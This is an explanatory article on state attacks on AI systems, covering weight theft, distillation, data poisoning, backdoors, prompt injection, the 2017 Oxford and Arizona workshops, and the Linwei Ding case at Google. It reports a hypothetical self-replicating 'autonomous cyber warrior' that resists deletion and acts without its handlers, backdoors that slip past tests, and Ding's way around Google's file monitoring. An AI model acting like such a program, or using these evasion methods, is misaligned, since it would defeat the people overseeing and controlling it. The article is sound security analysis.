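# Nation-state attacks on AI systems, and with them

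## What states can attack in an AI system, and what they can do with one

A nation-state attack on artificial intelligence (AI) is an attempt by a government, or by a group working on its orders or with its support, to steal, copy, corrupt or destroy someone else's AI system. Security specialists call these attackers state actors. They often target private companies, because these build most of the leading systems. State actors can also use AI systems to attack other people. A spy, for example, can look for software flaws with the same model a programmer uses to find them. Researchers on AI risk raised both possibilities at workshops in 2017. The two threats call for different defences, but they are connected, because a government that steals a powerful model can use it in later attacks.

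### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network enormous quantities of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, selected datasets and rewards for good answers, and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of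 dollars, and the finished model is a set of computer files.

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, open or closed, are called frontier models. Developers also sell AI agents, which use software tools, such as a web browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent is more useful to a hacker than a chatbot, and also more worth hijacking, because it can act inside the organisation that uses it.

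A rival who cannot reach the weights can still learn from the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique is standard and has many legitimate uses, and some researchers have refined capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues. Distillation cannot directly push past the best existing model, because the student needs a teacher, but it can help a follower catch up cheaply. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this, because the product only works if users receive the model's answers.

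### The parts an attacker can reach

Security engineers usually ask whether an outsider can read what should stay secret (confidentiality), change what should stay intact (integrity), or stop what should keep running (availability). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies all three questions to AI. Asking them about each part of an AI system gives the following list of targets.

| Part of the system | What the attacker gains by stealing or copying it | By corrupting it | By destroying or blocking it |
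|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Raw material for a rival model, and any private information in it | The finished model behaves as the attacker wants, or simply works badly | The next training run starts late |
| Weights | The finished model, without the cost of training or the owner's supervision | A doctored copy takes the place of the original | The developer loses the model, unless it kept a clean backup |
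| Code and research secrets | Methods for building the next model as well as the present one | Hidden bugs slow training or spoil its results | Engineers have to repeat finished work |
| Chips and data centres | Computing power at the owner's expense | Tampered hardware gives hidden access to whatever runs on it | Training and service stop |
| Staff | Passwords, and know-how that nobody wrote down | A recruit alters data, code or weights from inside | The project loses people whom it cannot quickly replace |
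| Deployed interface | Use of the model on someone else's account, or enough answers to distil it | Crafted inputs make the running system misread, leak or misbehave | Everyone who depends on the model loses access |

Stealing data leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The best chance of catching the thief may come during exfiltration, the transfer of stolen data out of the victim's network, and a very large file is harder to move unnoticed than a small one.

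Weights are the obvious target, but a model that leads today will probably trail within a year or two. A thief who has the training code and the researchers' methods can try to build its successor, but needs chips, data and skilled people to do so. Stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them. A state that already has a strong AI industry might therefore reasonably prefer the methods, and a state without one might prefer the weights.

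Attackers can corrupt a model before or after it is trained. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage. Subversion can be much harder to find when it takes the form of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The model passes its tests unless they happen to include that trigger.

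An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misreads it, with no change to the model itself. The standard illustration, which the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* uses at length, is a few pieces of tape that make a self-driving car take a stop sign for a green light. That study dates from an earlier period of AI and mainly concerns image recognition, but its account of the attacker's motives still holds. An attacker may want to cause damage, slip something past an automated filter, or set off so many false alarms that the operator loses faith in the system and switches it off. The nearest equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which the attacker manipulates the system through malicious text, such as instructions hidden in a document that an agent will read.

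Nobody has established how much of this, if any, a state could do to a frontier model in secret. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and that some experts expect more capable models to hide such objectives better. Others expect ordinary security measures to be enough.

Banerjee and Aarne think availability is the best protected of their three categories, because companies lose revenue and customers when their services go down. This argument is persuasive for software faults and for crude attacks that flood a website with traffic. It is less persuasive for a foreign government that wants to keep a data centre offline for six months, because few customers pay anyone to prepare for that.

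### From stolen model to weapon

If someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's network, the model has been trained to refuse, separate filters check requests for signs of misuse, and the developer can close the account. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it without the developer's filters or an account. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, said of open-weight models in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once users run the model themselves. This also applies to a closed model whose weights have been stolen.

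*AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could distribute the stripped-down version at scale, and that the theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" for the victim's country. The second claim looks too strong for a theft of weights alone. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. An attacker who wants a capable model without supervision can download one for free, so theft gains him the difference between that model and the best. That difference could still matter a great deal in hacking, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that others miss. It would matter more if the leading developers pulled further ahead or stopped releasing their best models to the public.

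An attacker who steals a model's weights also needs hardware to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips on which large models run). Most users of a model that size will rent it from a cloud company, which can check identities, keep logs and limit use. A government with its own data centres can run the model without those controls.

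A state that corrupts a model can use it as a weapon without stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that writes subtly insecure software only when it recognises an American code base. Its victims would install the vulnerabilities themselves. A state that has AI tools for finding software flaws can also use them against an AI company.

Much of this remains hypothetical. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, though a good intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal one.

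### What a state has that a criminal lacks

Criminals already attack AI systems for money. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, reported a marked rise during 2026 in "LLM-jacking", the theft of AI accounts and computing power (LB.ua, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*). Google's researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Other groups, both criminal and state-linked, break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense, so the technique alone is a poor guide to who is behind an attack.

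States and criminals have different motives for attacking AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely culprits for corrupting a frontier model, because the work is difficult and the returns are small. A fraudster could bias a model that traders rely on and bet on the price movement, but they judge that simpler frauds pay better. Stealing weights is a more plausible business for a criminal, who could sell them or demand a ransom. A state does not need the operation to make money. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives two reasons a state might attack a company close to automating AI research. The state may want to acquire the capability, or it may want to stop a rival from having it, which doesn't require stealing anything.

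The most capable states have far greater means than other attackers. The same standard is named after the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, set out for protecting model weights. For that level, RAND assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use access their state has built up over decades. These figures are a planning assumption about the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable institutions. The average government hacking team's methods may be little better than a competent gang's.

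A state's patience and reach may matter more than its budget. A criminal gang needs to make money fairly soon, but an intelligence service can recruit an employee, or help a suitable graduate get a job, and wait. Most of the locks in the building don't stop an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. An intelligence service can also tamper with equipment before the victim buys it, which is hard to do without influence over a factory or a shipping route.

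A criminal can bribe or threaten a company, but a government can also use the law. It can legislate for the companies and citizens under its jurisdiction and, where it has the legal power, order them to hand something over and keep quiet about it, so it may not need to break into anything. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns countries that rely on foreign AI that the producing state could revoke their access to closed models and regulate which open-weight models its own firms and its allies may use. It advises these countries to keep lawful copies of open weights and the hardware to run them.

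Banerjee and Aarne point out that even a well-funded intelligence service cannot attack everything at once, and that it may hesitate to use a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the maker) on a minor target, since the victim may discover the flaw and patch it. A state that is caught also risks sanctions and retaliation, so it has good reason to let somebody else carry out the attack, or to make it look as if somebody else did.

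### Who did it, and who is to blame

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. The answer is seldom a plain yes or no to the question of whether a state was responsible. It is more useful to place the government's involvement on a scale, from the heaviest to the lightest:

1. The state orders the attack. Its own officers carry it out, or outsiders do so on its instructions.
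2. The state supports the attack with money, tools, information or encouragement, and leaves the attackers to run it.
3. The state tolerates the attack. It could stop the people responsible and chooses not to.
4. The state merely knows of the attack. Its services have found out, but they have no hand in it and may have no means of stopping it.

An employee who steals from his company only to enrich himself, without any government's knowledge, falls outside the scale, even if he later does business in a rival country.

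The idea of such a scale dates back at least to 2012, when *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) proposed a "spectrum of state responsibility" for cyberattacks. Healey argued that analysts were fixated on identifying the attacking machines first and working up from there, which rarely succeeded. Policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and Healey wanted them to start with the nation, holding it responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or that its citizens conduct. This gives governments a reason to police their own hackers, but it also lets an attacker shift the blame to a third country by routing an operation through that country's computers.

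According to *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines behind an intrusion. Linking those machines to the person, organisation or state that is legally responsible is still hard, partly because attackers can use technical deception and partly because the legal rules are few and vague.

People also define "state" attacks differently. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a European think tank, uses "state-backed" for any level of state involvement from encouragement upwards. Canada's official position, in a collection maintained by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, is that a state is legally responsible for outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government that only encourages a group of hackers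 could therefore be behind a "state-backed" operation in the think tank's sense without meeting Canada's test. Newspapers and companies rarely explain which sense they mean.

The Canadian text distinguishes legal attribution from technical attribution, which identifies the actor, and from political attribution, which publicly denounces one. It adds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an accusation. States can have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing evidence can expose the spies or intercepted messages that produced it. But secrecy leaves outsiders to judge many accusations by the accuser's record and interests, and a government that wants to deny involvement can usually maintain some doubt.

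## The 2017 workshops that raised the threat

In February 2017 two groups of researchers met within a week of each other, one in Oxford and the other at Arizona State University, to work out how people might use AI to do harm. Four of the Arizona participants also helped write the Oxford report. The Arizona briefing on cybersecurity mostly concerns AI as a weapon, which its contributors expected states to build first. The Oxford report has more on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. Neither document has much on the theft of trained models.

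### Attackers and defenders in Arizona

The Arizona workshop ran from 24 to 26 February. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge credits three organisers: Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both the centre and Skype; Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft; and Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist who ran the Origins Project at Arizona State University (ASU). Tallinn and Elon Musk funded the workshop. About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists took part, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished, but the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop — Participant List* has only 29 names. The list includes Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and people from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for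 the American military.

Each participant could submit a worst-case scenario beforehand, set five to 25 years in the future and based on technology that existed or looked possible. Those whose scenarios were chosen led the sessions. In each session, a red team of about four people planned an attack and a blue team of about the same size tried to stop it. Security professionals use this exercise to find holes in their defences before an enemy does. The six sessions covered financial markets, political persuasion, war, cybersecurity, AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals, and people's growing dependence on automated advice.

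The cybersecurity session was titled "AI, Cybersecurity, and AI Attack Surfaces". An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can get into a system. Kathleen Fisher, who chaired the computer science department at Tufts University, led the session. Three of the four red team members, who played the attackers, came from governments or a military alliance: John Launchbury from DARPA, Vinh Nguyen from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Mauno Pihelgas from NATO's cyber defence centre. The defenders were two academics and two Microsoft researchers. The session's main scenario was about a weapon of war, which is not very surprising given the red team's backgrounds.

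Fisher and Launchbury worried that someone would build a cyberweapon that could hide, resist every attempt to remove it, and spread from its target to the wider internet. Fisher described it as "malware on steroids". Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, had already spread beyond its target, and the new weapon would be stealthier and more independent. The blue team replied that AI good enough for such an attack would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team thought it could hide the activity behind something innocent, for example by getting people to play an addictive video game. Launchbury, who was on the attacking side, told Bloomberg that the defenders had not done well.

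### The autonomous cyber warrior

The full scenario is in a 20-page briefing, the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Four days before the workshop, the organisers emailed participants a paper on the scenarios and teams, in a message that Krauss (2017) forwarded. The sessions were private, but the briefing now circulates in a copy from papers that the US Justice Department released.

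Fisher, Launchbury and the other contributors to the cybersecurity chapter described an "autonomous cyber warrior", a program that gets into an enemy's most valuable networks and works out for itself what to disrupt. They thought AI would inevitably be used in cyberwarfare, because attacks and responses would happen at the speed of computers. Once one side had such a weapon, the others would need one too, or a new kind of defence.

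Getting in is difficult because valuable networks tend to be fairly isolated, and an attacker who gets in once can't count on doing so again. The program therefore copies itself inside the network. If the defenders delete an active copy, the program can reconstruct itself, and disguised caches hold pieces from which it can assemble new functions. It keeps changing its form. It also inserts itself into software the defenders trust, so its behaviour looks like that of a legitimate application.

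Isolation also cuts the program off from the people who sent it. They know little about the network when they release it, so they have to define its mission loosely. The program watches how the network behaves, maps it, and moves between machines by finding new flaws. It reads the information it finds, models what the enemy intends to do, and devises ways to stop them. It looks for chances to contact its handlers but can act on its own.

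Then it waits for a trigger, some behaviour in the enemy's systems that its designers have programmed it to detect. It may have to tell a real war from a training exercise, and it has only a "worm's eye view" from the machines it has infected. Once it acts, it might rewrite the tables that direct network traffic, replace plans with false ones or alter information about targets. The designers have to weigh its effectiveness against the harm of acting too soon, which could be very great if the enemy takes the sabotage for the opening of a war.

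The contributors expected nation states to build the first of these weapons, "with good intentions", to protect national interests. They also expected the technology to spread beyond states. Criminals could use it to disrupt police investigations, rob banks or steal companies' intellectual property, and its effects would become less predictable as it reached targets its designers never had in mind. A copy that misjudged its surroundings might take down a stock exchange or a flight control centre. Once the program was on the open internet, removing it might be prohibitively expensive. The contributors recommended kill switches and limited lifetimes, but admitted that restraining the weapon while keeping it useful would probably be very hard.

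They also considered whether these weapons might deter their own use, as nuclear weapons have. They noted that somebody would probably have to use one to devastating effect first, to show that it worked. Secrecy makes deterrence harder, because demonstrating a hidden program helps a rival work out what to look for, whereas a nuclear test shows what the bomb can do without helping a rival disarm it.

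### The evidence for "less than 15 years"

The contributors thought autonomous cyber warriors would probably start to appear in less than 15 years, before early 2032. Their evidence was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Research teams entered programs that looked for software flaws, patched them in their own systems and exploited them in their opponents' systems, all without human help. Immediately afterwards, the winning team entered a similar tournament against human hackers and came last. The contributors called the programs "still primitive" but compared them to early chess and Go programs, which had also lost to people before quickly coming to dominate.

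There is some reason to doubt the comparison. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the report that followed the Oxford workshop, lists features that make a task promising for AI: a perfect mathematical model or simulation, quick signals of progress, abundant data on how people do it, and no need for common sense. Chess has all of these. Finding a flaw in a program has several, because an attempted exploit either works or doesn't. Guessing an enemy's intentions from stray documents, alone and with one chance to get it right, has almost none. The Cyber Grand Challenge was therefore decent evidence that machines would learn to find and exploit flaws, but weak evidence for the rest of the scenario.

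The first half of the prediction has come true early. *When hackers are no longer human* (ASU News, 2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili, who was on the blue team in Arizona, now expects that the researchers who stop AI hackers may not be human either. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the security company Irregular's analysis of an AI-run hacking campaign, concludes that a general-purpose model with ordinary tools can do much of an advanced intrusion team's work. But that is still quite different from a program that operates alone in a sealed network for months, and the blue team's objection still applies there. An infected network is unlikely to have enough spare chips to run one of the largest models, and a program that consults a model elsewhere has to send messages out. An addictive video game can't provide cover on a network where nobody can connect to the internet. The attacker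 could install a much smaller model, but it would make more mistakes.

DARPA stayed interested in automated hacking and defence, and later ran an AI Cyber Challenge. The challenge's schedule, AIxCC (2025), lists Fisher as director of one of the agency's offices.

### Attacks on AI itself in the Arizona briefing

Fisher's session had two subjects under its title. The organisers marked the first, AI attacks on computers, devices and infrastructure, as the focus. The second, "Manipulation & Disruption of AI Systems", takes up one bullet point in a chapter of about five pages.

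The bullet point comes in a passage on defensive agents, programs that would patrol a friendly network and respond to intruders faster than people can. The contributors list four ways these agents might go wrong. An agent might mistake routine maintenance for an attack and block it. It might copy itself to someone else's network and start defending that. Two friendly agents might mistake each other for enemies. An adversary might also get hold of an agent, or reverse-engineer it, and reconfigure it to attack its own side. The contributors call this last possibility "silent compromise", and suggest that an agent facing certain defeat should destroy itself before the enemy can tamper with it. A NATO research group was interested in the same kind of agent, and *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop the group held in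 2017.

Other parts of the event came closer to the problem. The chapter on war mentions attacks on an opponent's military sensors, combined with false signals aimed at its commanders. The chapter on financial markets describes deceptive trading that misleads other participants about the state of a market where most trading is automatic. Horvitz told Bloomberg about research on making self-driving cars misread stop signs. The participants evidently knew that an attacker could fool an AI system, but they put most of their effort into other things.

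The ASU Origins Project briefing does not mention theft of a model's weights. In it, cyber warriors steal information and intellectual property, and criminal networks and companies copy hacking systems, but nobody steals a trained model for its own value. This omission was more reasonable in 2017 than it would be now, because so much AI research was available to download that spies had much less reason to steal it. Researchers often published their code with their papers, and others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues observed.

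### The Oxford report

CSER lists an invitation-only workshop called "Bad Actors and AI" on 19 February 2017, which is almost certainly the Oxford one. The participants were specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, writes that they talked for two days and that some of them then did months of further research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out a year after the workshop, with 26 authors from 14 institutions. It covers only deliberate harm from technology that existed at least as an early demonstration or seemed plausible within five years.

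The main argument is that AI could do the human labour that limits some attacks. A fraudster who sends one crude email to a million people will fool very few of them. He would fool a larger share if he studied each victim and wrote a message that seemed to come from a friend, a technique known as spear phishing, but he can't do this a million times. AI that did the research and writing would let him send tailored messages on that scale. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, and to make new ones possible. They also expected attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to attribute.

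"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computers and networks, including attacks that trick the people who use them. Physical security covers drones, vehicles and robots. In one fictional scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. States appear as attackers in all three domains, alongside criminals and terrorists. The report describes the political dangers as greatest under authoritarian governments, which could use AI to sort through surveillance data they already collect but cannot afford to pay people to read.

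Almost none of this had happened yet. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported no publicly documented attack that used AI, and its examples of AI in hacking came from researchers who were trying to improve security. Researchers at ZeroFox had built a system that wrote a tailored tweet for each target and persuaded a high proportion to click on a link. Others had trained a program to alter malicious software until antivirus products no longer recognised it. In a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The paper also noted that an investigator may be unable to tell whether AI, a person or a simple script wrote a fraudulent email, so attacks using AI could have happened without being documented.

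### What the Oxford authors saw inside AI systems

Brundage and colleagues gave three examples of weaknesses specific to AI systems. An attacker can poison the training data, present adversarial examples, or exploit flaws in the goals that designers give an autonomous system. These weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs, and they can make a system that outperforms people at a task fail at it in ways no person would.

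An organisation that replaces many human workers with copies of one model also takes on a new risk. A corrupt or confused guard affects one gate, but if a thousand robots run identical software or take orders from one server, an attacker who finds a single weakness can make them all fail at once. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" gives as its worst case an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could turn them on civilians or their own side. It also warns that companies could make themselves easier to attack by installing AI-based security products, because few people had tried to make those products robust against attackers who expect them.

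The Oxford report mentions the theft of models only briefly. It notes that a successful intruder may gain access to the algorithms or trained models behind a system. It also describes "model extraction", in which an outsider works out a remote system's parameters by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, and suggests research on hardware that would prevent copying. The report acknowledges that restricting access to AI code would not fully prevent misuse, partly because determined and well-funded actors "can use espionage to obtain such code". This half-sentence remark is the closest the report comes to the later worry about states stealing frontier models.

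### What they recommended

The Oxford participants feared a vicious circle. Policymakers who did not understand the technology might pass bad laws, and researchers who worried about bad laws, or about their field's reputation, might avoid the subject altogether. The first two of the report's four recommendations aim to prevent this:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses, and should avoid measures that hinder research unless the benefits justify them.
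2. AI researchers should take seriously that others can use their work for harm, let this influence what they study, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
4. The discussion should include more people, from civil society and national security experts to businesses and the general public.

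These recommendations cover who should talk to whom, and it would be hard to check whether anyone had followed them. The research priorities are more specific. To learn from computer security, Brundage and colleagues proposed heavy use of red teams, mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, and confidential channels for reporting flaws. They wanted researchers to develop a culture of responsibility through education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers. They also asked for work on technical and legal remedies, including studies of whether governments could monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI.

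The most contentious priority was openness. The authors asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share them only with trusted organisations. They also raised the idea of "central access", which is roughly how developers now sell closed models. OpenAI was a co-author, and its statement *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) endorses risk assessments and selective sharing as possible solutions.

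Central access keeps valuable files in a few places that a spy can identify. The paper noted this problem with centralised defences in general, because a break-in at the centre does more damage, but did not apply it to the models themselves.

### Those who thought the danger exaggerated

Other people raised related questions in the same year. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) introduces it as the sequel to one held in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which Brundage and colleagues later cited as an example of ethical standards for the field. They also cited a 2017 report by Allen and Chan that covered many of the same topics but focused more on American national security. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever succeeds in AI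 "will become the ruler of the world".

A year after Putin's remark, policymakers, scholars and technical experts met at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to discuss AI and nuclear deterrence. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) records that they disagreed sharply. Some believed an AI arms race had already begun, while others thought people had exaggerated the consequences for international security, at least in the near term. AI systems made too many mistakes, depended on unreliable data and could handle only narrow problems, and nobody could explain how they reached their conclusions. Partly for these reasons, the United States kept AI out of its most important security systems.

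Some people in Arizona had doubts too. Krauss, who chaired the board of sponsors of the group behind the Doomsday Clock, told Bloomberg that some things "we think of as cataclysmic may turn out to be just fine". Nguyen, one of Fisher's attackers, later urged participants in a National Academies discussion of AI and hacking to "cut through the hype" and look at what adversaries might really do with the technology. Even the Oxford authors disagreed among themselves and left open whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in the long run. Seven years later, researchers were still sorting through the arguments in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

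The doubters at Livermore were right that AI in 2018 was too unreliable for most military work, and anyone who expected a cyber warrior within a year or two would have been wrong. But that unreliability was a reason to worry more about attacks on AI systems, because an enemy can easily mislead a system that misreads its data even without interference. Participants at the same meeting warned that data collections are "easily polluted" and counted the ability to poison an adversary's training data among Russia's advantages.

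## Insiders and intruders at Google, OpenAI and other AI companies

The researchers who met in 2017 wrote very little about theft from AI companies. In the best-documented theft since then, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents that his job entitled him to read. American prosecutors charged him with stealing to benefit China's government. A jury convicted him, but the judge later ruled that prosecutors had not proved the connection to that government. Hackers have also broken into OpenAI and Fireworks AI, apparently without any government's help.

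### What Linwei Ding took

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run many AI models, work efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. At trial, prosecutors said he stole more than 2,000 pages.

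The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, which together describe much of how Google builds an AI supercomputer. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for itself. Two cover Google's GPU systems, and two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The documents also describe the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

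None of the seven categories covers a trained model's weights, and anyone using the documents would still have to build the data centre. Ding's start-up planned to sell software for managing large groups of chips, which is probably the part of Google's system easiest for a small company to imitate.

### How he moved the files, and how Google found out

Google's defences looked reasonable on paper. It logged file transfers and monitored for confidential data leaving the network. If an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team received an alert. Google also automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China.

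Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors alleged that this got him past the monitoring system, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The method required only ordinary office computer skills.

The uploads began on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month plus stock. Ding spent five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he did not tell Google about his role at either company.

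Google had a chance to catch Ding in December 2023. On the 2nd, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and on the 8th he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. On three days that week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance to make him appear to be at work. Prosecutors later said that Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which would be after he signed the statement.

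Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was 19 months old. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

Google evidently had a record of the uploads all that time but no particular reason to look at it until Ding had to appear in front of investors to promote a business. An agent of an intelligence service would not need to do that, and might well have caught the plane before Google checked the record.

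### What the court found about China

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. To prove theft, prosecutors have to show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would suffer. To prove economic espionage, they have to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents.

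Ding argued that the espionage charges should fail because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the text of the law does not require government involvement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese state or knew that he would, but not that anyone in its government had heard of him.

The prosecutors' evidence in the indictment came mainly from Zhisuan's paperwork. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies to encourage AI. In December he applied to a government "talent programme" in Shanghai, one of many that offer money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge back from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China match the computing infrastructure of other countries. A company memo that month proposed selling services to state agencies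 and universities. After the trial, prosecutors added that Ding had intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Ding's lawyers said that he had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, and that they did not qualify as trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours.

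Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, in large part because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, at least seven months before the presentation, the application and the memo. Chhabria also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government connections, or that Ding planned to give the government any secrets. He found that the evidence merely suggested Ding later came to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

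For now, the case falls outside the scale of state responsibility, though this may change because the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal. The Chinese government's policies and talent programmes had created demand for what Ding had to sell, and the government might have gained a good deal if Zhisuan had succeeded, but that is quite different from running a spy inside Google. The department's announcement of the verdict may mislead readers, because it quotes an FBI official saying that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government".

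On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, saying that Zhisuan was defunct and that Ding might have to leave the country. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing.

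On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, an accusation that doesn't depend on a link to the Chinese state. The department also said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan, which MiraclePlus denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

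### The hacker in OpenAI's messages

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems in which OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

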